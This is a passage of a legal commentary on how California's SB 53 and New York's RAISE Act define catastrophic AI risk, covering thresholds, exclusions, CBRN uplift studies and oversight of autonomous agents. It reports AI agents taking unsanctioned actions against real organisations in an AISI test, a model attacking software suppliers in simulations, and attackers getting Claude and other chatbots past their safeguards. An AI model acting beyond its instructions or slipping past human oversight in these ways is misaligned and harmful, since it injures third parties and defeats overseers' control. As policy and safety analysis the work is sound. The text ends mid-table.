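The second condition concerns the developer's activities as well as the model's. Storage is one of the listed activities, so a company may contribute to a disaster without ever offering its model to anyone. If it keeps the model's weights on a badly protected server, and thieves copy them and have the model attack a power grid on its own, the poor storage helped cause the attack.

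"Contribute" is weaker than "cause". A Rhode Island liability bill, by comparison, covers injuries "factually and proximately caused" by a model. Under California's standard jury instructions for negligence, a person's conduct is a cause of harm if it was a substantial factor, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, even if it was not the only cause. A separate New York bill on automated decisions treats a factor as substantial if, among other things, it can alter the outcome. Under an early version of the RAISE Act, the test was whether the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". That phrase may be the best plain-English guide to what "materially contribute" means now.

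Several people can contribute materially to the same harm. Suppose a model breaks into a water company through a control system that the company had failed to update for three years, using a password that an employee had sold. The company and the employee share the blame, but the model's developer still made a material contribution if the attack depended on the model's ability to find a way through the network. If the model had only translated the ransom note, the developer would have a good argument that the attack would have happened the same way without the model.

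### Counting people

An incident with exactly 50 deaths does not meet the scale condition, and one with 51 does.

Deaths and serious injuries probably count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would meet the condition with a total of 55. The law refers to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", which most naturally describes one group of people who each died or were seriously injured. A company could argue that the law requires 51 deaths or 51 serious injuries, but that reading would exclude an attack with 50 deaths and 50 serious injuries, which is a strange result for a law about mass casualties.

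An attack that kills 40 people and causes $900 million in damage meets neither threshold, and the law does not allow combining deaths and property damage to reach one.

These near misses matter less in a risk assessment than they might seem to, because in practice hardly anyone can forecast a death toll precisely. A company may well conclude that an attack would most likely cause 40 deaths and $900 million in damage, but it could rarely rule out 51 deaths. If the same attack had a one-in-four chance of killing more than 50 people, the company would have to ask whether that part of the risk was material. LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not be bad enough to report, which is a correct reading of the text.

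The exact number matters much more after an event. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". If an attack kills exactly 50 people, the developer could say that this risk never materialised, because the risk was of more than 50 victims. The state could answer that this was the very attack the company had warned of in its own assessment, and that only luck kept the toll down. The developer's reading fits the words better. (It might still have to report the attack under another heading, such as loss of control.)

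Neither law defines "serious injury". California's Penal Code has a similar term, "serious bodily injury", which includes concussions and broken bones. New York's penal law is stricter and generally requires a substantial risk of death or some lasting harm, but its car insurance law uses the exact term "serious injury" and includes any fracture. An explosion that broke 60 people's wrists and caused no worse harm could therefore count or not, depending on which definition a court borrowed. One could also argue that severe psychological harm counts, because both laws use "serious *physical* injury" in the 24-hour disclosure rule but omit "physical" here.

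### Counting damage

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, property can be "tangible or intangible", and the RAISE Act has the same definition. Stolen cryptocurrency and trade secrets can therefore count toward the $1 billion threshold, as can fire damage to buildings.

A fall in share value does not count as damage. If a model breaks into a listed company, causing $80 million in repair costs and a $2 billion fall in market value, the damage under the law is $80 million. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this rule as a recent amendment but gives no reason for it. One good reason is that share prices react to news, so a frightening headline could otherwise make a modest breach count as a catastrophe under the law.

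The rule covers a loss in the *value* of equity, so if a model stole $1.5 billion of shares from their owners, the theft would presumably still count as a loss of property. The rule also mentions only equity, so it is unclear whether a fall in the price of a company's bonds is "damage to property."

Whether lost income counts is a bigger uncertainty. When a cyberattack stops a factory for two weeks, much of the cost is lost sales, and it isn't clear that these are a loss of property, since the company never had the money. A ransom payment and ruined machines clearly are. A developer that wanted to keep an incident below $1 billion would have a strong incentive to leave out the lost sales.

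### Whether the single incident applies to deaths

The phrase "arising from a single incident" comes directly after the words about property. Courts sometimes apply a phrase like this only to the words just before it, in which case the property damage would have to come from one incident but the deaths could come from any number.

On this reading, the prongs would not apply to deaths either, because they are part of the same condition, a single incident "involving a frontier model doing any of the following". Any foreseeable and material risk of 51 deaths from a frontier model would be catastrophic, as in the example of the clinics' 60 patients, and the list of prongs would limit only the risks to property. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists deaths and property damage separately and then states that "such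 harm must arise from a single incident" in which a model does one of the listed things. Goodwin and LawAI also apply the condition to both.

### When a campaign is one incident

Neither law defines "incident". The word limits the event that causes the harm, but the harm can be spread out. A single release of a pathogen could kill people in 40 countries over a year, and all those deaths would arise from one incident.

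It is harder to classify a series of similar attacks. Suppose a model, acting with no meaningful human oversight, infects 60 companies with ransomware at a cost of $20 million each, for a total of $1.2 billion. (Assume that all of this is ransom and ruined equipment, since with enough lost sales in the figure the total might not reach $1 billion at all.) Much then depends on how the attack happened:

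- If the model slips the ransomware into an update from a supplier that all 60 companies use, and their systems lock up the same night, this is a single incident by any ordinary use of the word.
- If the model breaks into the companies one at a time over eight months, through a different weakness in each, there are probably 60 incidents of $20 million.
- If the model finds one weakness in a popular program and uses it against all 60 companies within a week, either answer is defensible.

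Insurers and their customers have fought over a similar question for decades, because many policies limit the payout for each "occurrence". In 1994 a federal appeals court applying California law held that damage to the plaster of 28 homes was one occurrence, because it all came from one manufacturer's failure to give a warning. But in 2007 New York's highest court held that each person's exposure to asbestos in General Electric's turbines was a separate occurrence. These courts were interpreting insurance contracts, so their decisions are only a rough guide. If judges relied on them, the week of attacks through one weakness could be one incident in California and 60 in New York, even though the wording is identical.

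In California, a company can also cite the removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July draft of SB 53 as evidence that a campaign is not enough.

The question is again easier for a developer writing a risk assessment than it is after the event, because the developer only has to find one foreseeable incident that is large enough. A model that can break into 60 companies separately can quite possibly break into a supplier they share. If it can, the risk counts however a court would treat the separate attacks.

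### Information that is already public

The first exclusion covers risks from information that a model outputs if the public can get that information in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This follows from the Assembly committee staff's focus on marginal risk, since a model adds little danger by repeating information from a library book. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments to the bill added this exclusion and the one for federal activity.

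A developer cannot rely on a competitor's chatbot giving the same answer, because the other source must be something other than a *foundation* model. That term has no minimum amount of computing, so even a small model that anyone can download does not qualify. Without this limit, the first company to release a dangerous ability would have let all the others use the exclusion. The wording is less clear about a web page that somebody wrote with a chatbot's help, because the page is public and is not itself a model, but its contents came from one.

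The phrase "substantially similar form" will probably cause the most argument. Suppose the facts needed for an attack are spread over 200 technical papers, and a model puts them in order, fills two gaps and corrects a mistake. The exclusion should not apply, because each fact was public but the finished plan was not. The exclusion should apply if the model instead reproduces a page from one of the papers.

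*My takes on SB 1047* points out that SB 1047's narrower exclusion covered only information reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person". SB 53 has no such limit, so a developer could argue that a paper in an obscure journal is public even if only a few hundred specialists could find or understand it. This matters most for biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is in such papers.

The exclusion has much less effect on the other two prongs because it applies to information that a model outputs. A model does more than repeat public information when it breaks into a bank with a well-known technique or copies itself to an outside server by following a public manual.

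### Lawful activity of the federal government

The second exclusion covers risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". If the US military lawfully used a frontier model in a cyber operation that destroyed $2 billion of a hostile state's equipment, the developer would not have to treat the operation as a catastrophic risk.

The exclusion covers only lawful acts, and it does not mention state agencies, local agencies or foreign governments. It also shouldn't cover every risk that begins on a government computer. If criminals carried out an attack with a model stolen from a federal laboratory, the danger would come from the criminals. A private contractor that runs a model for a federal agency is a harder case, because neither law explains when a contractor's work is a government activity.

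Luskin objects that lawful government activity can still be deadly, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which did lasting harm to people's health. An employee who foresaw a similar disaster from a government's use of AI could not report it as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. States have little power to regulate the federal government, which is the usual reply to this objection. But these laws regulate private developers, and the states might have been able to require a developer to assess such dangers without telling any federal agency what to do.

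### Harm involving other software

The third exclusion applies when a model worked in combination with other software and did not materially contribute to the harm. Suppose a hospital's control software uses a frontier model to write its daily status emails, and a bug in the control software shuts down the ventilators, killing 60 patients. The exclusion would apply because the model was part of the system but had nothing to do with the deaths.

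This exclusion is unlikely to offer developers much more than that. Nearly every AI agent combines a model with other software, such as a web browser and a program that runs the code the model writes. If a model chooses the targets and writes the commands for a cyberattack, it has contributed a great deal to the attack, even if the surrounding software sends the commands.

The main definition requires a material contribution from the developer, and the exclusion adds that the model itself must have materially contributed. The difference matters when a company builds both the model and the software around it. The company's use of the combined system might contribute to a disaster caused entirely by the other software, and the exclusion makes clear that such a disaster does not count.

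### Whether the definition is too narrow

Critics of SB 53 object most to the scale and single-incident conditions. Luskin calls the standard "too high" and arbitrary. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths "through separate channels and at different times", which might not count because no single incident is large enough. Similarly, a model might steal well over $1 billion through many small thefts and still not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

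Supporters of a narrow definition can reply that these laws were never meant to cover every harm from AI. In SB 53's findings, legislators wrote that they wanted to warn the public of serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. The California committee called the bill "very light-touch", but Iwry reports that industry representatives still complained that its definition of catastrophic risk was too broad. A developer can test thoroughly for a few kinds of disaster, but might test less well if it had to look for every way a model could hurt a dozen people. Other laws also still apply to smaller harms, because both statutes leave existing duties and remedies in place.

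This is a good defence of a high threshold. A limit of 20 people would be no less arbitrary than 50, and it would hardly change a developer's tests, since a model that can help to kill 51 people can usually help to kill 20. It is a weaker defence of the single-incident condition. Software is unusually well suited to repeating a small act thousands of times, so many small crimes are one of the more likely ways for an autonomous model to do $1 billion of damage. The July draft's wording would have covered such crimes with little extra work for developers, who have to test for autonomous crime anyway.

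The high threshold is also harder to justify when applied to whistleblowers than to developers. A company's safety team can spend months on a forecast, while an employee who sees something alarming has to guess the number of victims before deciding whether to speak. LawAI notes that New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. California could lower the threshold for employees' reports alone without requiring developers to run additional tests.

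## Expert-level assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

The weapons prong covers "expert-level assistance" in the "creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. It is the only one of the three prongs in which the model's role is to help someone else. Human supervision makes no difference, because a chemist who reads and approves every line of a model's advice on a nerve agent is still getting assistance.

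"Assistance" requires someone to assist, normally a person or a group. If a model ran an automated laboratory and made a pathogen entirely on its own initiative, it would not be assisting anyone, and the other two prongs would fit better. The weapons prong could apply alongside the autonomous-conduct prong if a person had asked for the pathogen and then left the model to make it.

### Whose level "expert-level" describes

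"Expert-level" could describe the help, in which case a model provides expert-level assistance when its advice is as good as a specialist's, whoever receives it. The phrase could also describe the recipient, and would then cover only assistance that is useful to someone who already knows the field.

Suppose a history student cannot keep a batch of cells alive, and a model finds the mistake in the student's notes and explains how to fix it. This is expert-level assistance on the first reading, because any virologist would have quickly spotted the mistake and told the student the same thing, but not on the second, because no virologist would have needed the help.

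What a developer has to test depends on whether "expert-level" describes the help or the person receiving it. If it describes the help, the developer has to compare the model's advice with that of specialists and consider every kind of user. If it describes the recipient, the developer can ignore novices but has to recruit scientists and test whether the model lets them do something they otherwise could not.

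The first reading is better because "expert-level" modifies "assistance" in the statute. The bill's history also supports it, since legislators were most worried about novices, whom the other reading would leave out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), warns of models "enabling untrained malicious actors to create deadly biological weapons". SB 53's findings also rely on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Newsom's expert group (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). In a passage that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes, the group wrote that evidence of CBRN risks "for novices" had grown.

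A stricter version of the first reading requires the help to raise a novice to an expert's level of performance. The word "providing" doesn't support this, since a model can provide excellent advice to someone who lacks the skill to follow it. But the developer's work must also materially contribute to the harm, and advice that nobody can use contributes nothing. A developer therefore needs to know both how good the advice is and what people manage to do with it, and these questions have turned out to have quite different answers.

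Neither law specifies how rare the expertise has to be. Thousands of people have a doctorate in microbiology, but very few have ever worked on a biological weapon. A developer that compared its model only to weapons specialists could conclude that it was far below expert level when it was already as useful as a postdoctoral researcher. A sensible minimum is the knowledge that an attacker lacks and would otherwise have to get from a trained specialist.

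### Assistance with creation or release

"Assistance" is broad enough to cover actions, such as writing the software for a laboratory robot or filling in an order for equipment, as well as advice. Help counts whether or not the model detects what the work is for, so it includes help a user obtains by falsely claiming to be developing a vaccine.

Creation presumably includes every step towards a working weapon, from choosing an agent to producing it in quantity. Advice on acquiring ingredients should count too, because getting them is part of making the weapon. Help with stealing a finished weapon is harder to fit in, because the thief creates nothing. It would be outside the prong unless a court treated the theft as a first step towards release.

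The word "release" suits gases and germs better than bombs. A group that stole a nuclear warhead and detonated it with a model's help would probably be releasing a weapon, since armed forces use "release" for dropping or firing one. Still, legislators could have avoided the doubt by writing "use" instead.

### Weapons without a definition

California's Penal Code already has a definition that legislators could have borrowed. Section 11417, in Counsel Stack's copy, defines a "weapon of mass destruction", gives long lists of chemical agents, and includes the intentional release of industrial agents as a weapon. SB 53 doesn't refer to this section, and the RAISE Act has no list of its own.

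The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty, takes another approach. Its "general purpose criterion" forbids any germ or toxin unless a peaceful purpose justifies its type and quantity, and the treaty has no list of forbidden germs. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), an entry in a biosecurity competition, calls this breadth one of the convention's strengths but argues that new technology is outpacing the definition.

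Defining a weapon by its purpose suits the weapons prong well, because a list of known agents would leave out any new one that a model helped to design. A purpose-based definition also covers ordinary industrial chemicals. If a group sabotaged a factory so that toxic gas drifted into a town, the group would have turned the gas into a weapon by releasing it, even though the factory's owner never made one.

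Growing a pathogen is a step in creating a biological weapon, whether or not a flask of it counts as a weapon before anyone has built a device to spread it.

### Seven cases

The easiest case to rule out is a student who asks a model how nerve agents affect the body and gets an explanation found in any pharmacology textbook. This is hardly expert-level help with making a weapon, and the exclusion for public information would rule it out anyway.

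That exclusion should not protect a model that combines scattered public facts into a usable plan. Such help is also expert-level, because much of a specialist's expertise is knowing which papers to trust and what order the steps must follow.

Troubleshooting for a novice is the clearest case on the other side. A man with no training describes what he sees when a procedure he copied keeps failing, and the model identifies what has gone wrong. He didn't know which advice he needed, so the model's help matters even if, as the developer might object, the same advice is in a published manual.

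Whether a model gives a trained scientist expert-level assistance depends on what the model adds. A microbiologist who wants to build a weapon may know nothing about how particles travel through the air. Supplying that knowledge would count as expert-level assistance, even though the user is an expert in another field, but only tidying up the microbiologist's spreadsheets would not.

An accident in legitimate research falls outside the prong because nobody is creating a weapon. This is true even if a model gives a vaccine laboratory expert-level help modifying a virus that then escapes and kills 1,000 people, far more than the threshold. An accident at a weapons laboratory would count, because the prong covers help with creating a weapon and doesn't require anyone to have intended its release. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.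 That leak would have met the definition if a frontier model had helped to produce the anthrax.

Conventional explosives are not covered either, however many people they kill. A model that taught a group to build a truck bomb likely to kill 200 people would not create a catastrophic risk under this prong. The same advice would count if the bomb was meant to spread radioactive material.

The last case is a specialised biology or chemistry model. One reason the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives for concern about chemical weapons is a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, some apparently deadlier than any known agent. SB 53 would not have covered that system, because it was too specialised to be a foundation model and far too small to be a frontier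 model. The law would apply if a frontier model operated such a tool for a user who could not have operated it alone, since the frontier model would then be providing the expertise.

### The abilities developers have to measure

The wording covers several abilities, and no single test measures them all. The most discussed is troubleshooting, which depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice and seldom write down. The table lists the main abilities and the usual ways of testing them.

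| Ability | Typical test | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting | Difficult questions written by specialists, such as the Virology Capabilities Test | Whether a novice could ask the right question and act on the answer |
| Planning a project | Teams write a plan with the model's help, and specialists grade it | Whether the plan would work in a laboratory |
| Designing a molecule or genetic sequence | Automated design tasks with harmless sequences | Whether the design would behave as predicted in a living thing |
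| Acquiring materials | Exercises in which testers ask the model where and how to buy them | Whether suppliers would notice and refuse |
| Supporting laboratory work | Trials in which some people have the model and others don't | How much better a newer model would do |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students tested whether chatbots could help people without special training make a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour, the students had got past the chatbots' safeguards and had a list of four candidate pathogens, with protocols for making them and advice on suppliers. The committee's staff took this as a sign that chatbots could lower the barriers to such work. But the exercise did not include laboratory work, which is where a novice would be most likely to fail.

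Another kind of test checks a model's safeguards by measuring how often it refuses prompts. BioTIER, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 542 biology prompts in three tiers, ranging from topics that SecureBio would restrict for everyone to harmless biology. A model could refuse every dangerous prompt and still have the knowledge in its weights, so a good score doesn't show that it lacks the abilities covered by the weapons prong.

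### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, half of them in biological subjects. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, over eight weeks in summer 2025. Their five tasks together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that biologists use routinely.

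The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Nobody received a protocol or any instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI models, and participants had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

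The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

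Assembling DNA went much worse. The models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI made their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. On this task the models arguably did not provide expert-level assistance, regardless of their scores on written tests. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

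Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

### What the trial can show about later models

The main result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because so few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. It would have detected a tripling about 75% of the time.

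A modest effect could also matter legally. If a group had a 5% chance of producing a pathogen without AI, an improvement of 1.4 times would raise that to 7%. If the attack would kill thousands of people, a court that weighed probability against magnitude could well find the extra two percentage points of risk material.

The work was in some ways easier than it would be for a real attacker, because the laboratory was fully equipped, the materials were in stock, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But participants also had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask another person for help, which made the work harder.

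The trial's biggest limitation is the age of the models. Nearly all were from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 arrived when the trial had about two weeks left. Wrong DNA sequences were one of the main obstacles, and later models may no longer make this kind of mistake. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology systems that make fewer such errors, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A developer that relied on this trial in a risk assessment of a late 2026 model would be using evidence about products several generations older.

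The trial still offers developers a lesson that is likely to last: a high score on written questions can greatly overstate how useful a model is to a beginner. It does not show that beginners will always fail. Five people finished the core tasks in eight weeks without any AI, and more than half of the internet group completed the cell-growing task, which experts had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge.

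### Anthropic's tests with more experienced people

More recent tests have put more weight on trained users. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two trials of "uplift", the improvement in people's performance that comes from the model's help. One trial concerned virology protocols and the other a catastrophic biology scenario. Anthropic also had experts probe the model directly.

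To test Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had teams use it on one of two scientific problems, and specialists graded their reports. One problem involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. Of the 16 people on each problem, 13 on the bacteriophage problem and 14 on the rare earths problem said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

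These savings are large, but they are based on the opinions of graders and participants, and people often misjudge how long something would have taken them. The plans were also not very practical. No report so far, with any model, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and computation but had poor judgment about which technical details mattered. It tended to treat small variations on existing work as new and to cite papers that were only loosely relevant.

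### What Anthropic concluded about its models

Anthropic sorts its results by two thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a model with "CB-1" capabilities as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A "CB-2" model could replace the rare expert talent that is needed to develop a new one. The company has reached the same conclusion about each of its strongest models since June 2026:

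| Model | Date of assessment | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Yes | No, but "much less clear" than for earlier models |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Yes | No, with some uncertainty |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Yes | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Yes | No |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology tests. It had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these still limited its ability to substitute for scarce human experts.

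The CB-1 finding comes very close to the words of the statute. If a model can take someone with a basic background through the production of a known weapon, it is doing the job of the specialist whom that person would otherwise have needed. It would be hard for Anthropic to argue that its models have these capabilities but can't provide "expert-level assistance". (The company often writes that it "treats" a model as having them, which leaves room for the possibility that it is being cautious.)

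This doesn't mean that each release creates a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. A framework's thresholds concern capabilities that *could* pose such a risk, so it makes sense to test the model without safeguards. Whether a material risk remains after release depends partly on how well the safeguards work. Anthropic sells the same model in two forms for this reason. Claude Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

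Those safeguards can block legitimate work, because a toxicologist often needs the same help as a poisoner. In August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, after its filters had caught too many harmless ones. The model continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The weapons prong doesn't require this blocking or treat advice to an honest virologist as a harm, but it does give developers a reason to consider how to tell honest virologists from dishonest ones.

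Safeguards can also change after the developer publishes its assessment. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless prompts to answering about 57%. This helped users, but a similar rise in answers to dangerous prompts could turn a risk that was immaterial at release into a material one.

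Nuclear and radiological weapons get much less attention. The system card for Mythos 5.1 has a long section on chemical and biological risks but none on the other two, although the prong covers all four. Knowledge is a smaller part of the problem with a nuclear weapon because the material is so hard to get, so a developer could reasonably conclude that a model's advice adds little. But that conclusion needs some support, particularly for radiological weapons, which don't require enriched uranium or plutonium.

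### Whether novices or experts are the greater danger

People who worry mostly about novices argue that very few people have the skills to make a biological weapon, and hardly any of those few want to. A model that gave those skills to the far larger number of people who lack them would greatly enlarge the group of possible attackers. This reasoning is behind the California committee's phrase "untrained malicious actors", and CB-1 addresses a similar fear about people with a little training.

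The opposing argument is that models help most when the user can already tell good advice from bad. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results. A novice may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas an expert can discard the wrong answers and use the rest. Experts are also more likely to have a laboratory. A trained team might also make a new agent against which existing vaccines and detectors would be useless, while a novice would struggle even to copy an existing one.

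CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Their work may have had an innocent purpose, but the case shows that a developer can't treat scientific credentials as proof that a request is safe.

The evidence so far favors the second argument for the near future. In the laboratory trial, novices gained little from the models of 2025, and the clearest time savings in 2026 were among the teams working on Anthropic's scientific problems. This could change quickly if models stopped making the mistakes that held the novices back, or if companies that run laboratory experiments for customers made hands-on skill unnecessary. Novices also so outnumber experts that even a low success rate among them could pose the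 greater danger.

The statute covers both a novice who gets a specialist's advice on a known agent and a specialist who gets another specialist's advice on a new one, provided that "expert-level" describes the help. If a court decided that the phrase described the recipient instead, the statute would not cover the novice. CB-1 would then have little to do with the law, and CB-2 would become the relevant threshold.

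Even on the broader reading, the term "expert-level" leaves room for dispute. Much of what Mythos 5.2 did for the teams was reading papers and running calculations very quickly. A scientist could get the same help from several diligent assistants, none of them an expert. If that help let someone build a weapon two years sooner, it might contribute materially to an attack, but a developer could still argue that it was never "expert-level". The better answer is that reviewing virology literature takes a trained virologist, so doing it quickly and well is expert work.

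Developers' own thresholds can have a similar gap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August records a change to the company's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise and ignores other ways it might help. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Anthropic's question a little more broadly, as whether a model can substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. The difference matters for a model like Mythos 5.2, which seems much better at accelerating experts than at replacing them.

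Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what result would have put it above. Each model does a little better than the last, and each time the company decides that the improvement isn't enough to cross the threshold. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. The objection applies to the weapons prong too, because a developer that has never decided which of its test results would show expert-level assistance can keep concluding, in good faith, that its latest model doesn't provide it.

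## Conduct without meaningful human oversight, and cyberattacks

The autonomous-conduct prong covers conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack or one of four crimes. Goodwin applies this autonomy condition to cyberattacks as well as to the listed crimes. The grammar supports this reading, because the condition comes before the word "either".

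Human supervision can determine whether this prong applies, although it makes no difference under the weapons prong. The model must also be "engaging in" the conduct itself, so a model that writes malicious code for someone else to use is probably outside the prong, even if nobody supervised the writing.

### Whether one kind of human involvement is enough

The prong's condition is most naturally read as requiring that oversight, intervention and supervision all be absent, just as a house with "no heating, water or electricity" lacks all three. Conduct with any one of them therefore falls outside the prong. "Meaningful" presumably modifies all three words. Otherwise, clicking "continue" once during a month-long attack would count as intervention, and the prong would almost never apply.

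The terms "oversight," "intervention" and "supervision" overlap a good deal. Supervision suggests watching the model while it works, and intervention suggests changing or stopping what it is doing. Oversight is broader and might include reading the logs the next morning, although that is hard to call meaningful if the attack is already over.

The laws also don't specify how much of the conduct a person has to oversee. Suppose an attack lasts nine days, and on the fourth day the user, prompted by the model, chooses which of two banks to rob. A court could treat that one real decision as intervention in the whole campaign, or it could look only at the steps that caused the harm, which the user may never have seen. The second approach fits the purpose of the condition better, since almost any long attack will include a human decision somewhere.

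### What makes oversight meaningful

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions treat a person as involved in a decision only if that person knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A court could adapt this test to AI agents by requiring the overseer to understand what the agent was doing, review it in time to intervene, and be able to stop it.

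The overseer probably does not have to be trying to prevent harm, though this is less clear. A criminal who watches every step of a model's attack is supervising it in any ordinary sense of the word. Legislators also deleted "assist in" from the cyberattack wording in September 2025, which suggests they knew they were leaving out attacks that people run with a model's help. The opposing argument is that "human oversight" in discussions of AI safety usually means people keeping a system in check. On that reading, a gang leader who directs a model's attack is not overseeing it, so the prong applies. SB 53's instruction to interpret the law liberally and its finding that AI-enabled hacking is a catastrophic danger would support this argument.

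A developer might point to its own monitoring as human oversight. OpenAI, for example, lists universal monitoring of the full record of a model's activity among its measures for GPT-6 Astra. Monitoring by software isn't human oversight if no person looks at the results. If people review what the software flags, that may count as human oversight, but only of the flagged conduct. If an attack reached $1 billion in damage without anyone at the company noticing, that is good evidence that nobody was meaningfully overseeing it.

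### From typed commands to an unwatched week

If a criminal asks a model for each command, reads it and types it into a terminal, this clearly falls outside the prong, because a person supervises every step and carries out the attack.

Suppose instead that the criminal tells the model to extort money from a chain of hospitals, gives it a server and a budget, and goes away for a week. The prong covers this, because choosing a goal before the conduct begins isn't oversight of the conduct. If the criminal reads a summary every evening, coverage depends on whether the summaries are good enough to act on and whether a reply would change what the model does.

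A real campaign from September 2025 falls between these cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes attackers who manipulated its model Claude into carrying out intrusions "with minimal human oversight". People still made a few important decisions, such as approving the move from scouting a network to breaking into it. Minimal oversight may still be meaningful, so this campaign might have fallen outside the prong even if it had caused $1 billion in damage.

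A supervisor who approves actions without reading them is an easier case, because the oversight is only nominal. A night-shift worker who clicks "approve" 400 times an hour has nine seconds to review each action. If the worker doesn't use even that time to read them, they have the authority to stop the agent but don't know when to do so.

A company's agent may also exceed its instructions. Suppose a security firm has an agent test a client's network, and the agent moves on into the network of the client's software supplier. If the engineer on duty sees this and lets it continue, a human is supervising, though the firm may still be liable. But if the engineer's screen shows only the client's network, nobody is overseeing what the agent does in the supplier's network.

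The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face breach. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber test in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI's security team discovered this after noticing unusual data transfers. Staff had set up the test and were nominally in charge of it, but they had no meaningful oversight of actions they didn't know about. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra also carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

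The hardest case is one person watching many agents. If 200 agents each take ten actions a minute and the person can check one action every ten seconds, the person sees 0.3% of what they do. If the person checks actions at random, they would almost certainly miss a single destructive command. But if the software reliably paused every agent before a risky action until the person made a decision, one person might oversee all 200. Using a second AI model to review the other 99.7% would not satisfy the law, however good the model was, because the condition concerns human oversight.

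A developer writing a risk assessment doesn't have to settle these cases, because if the model can carry out an attack alone, some users will surely let it.

### What counts as a cyberattack

Neither law defines "cyberattack". The main computer-crime laws that apply in the two states have no offence by that name either, but they define several kinds of conduct that people would call cyberattacks.

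| Law | Entry alone | Damage or disruption |
|---|---|---|
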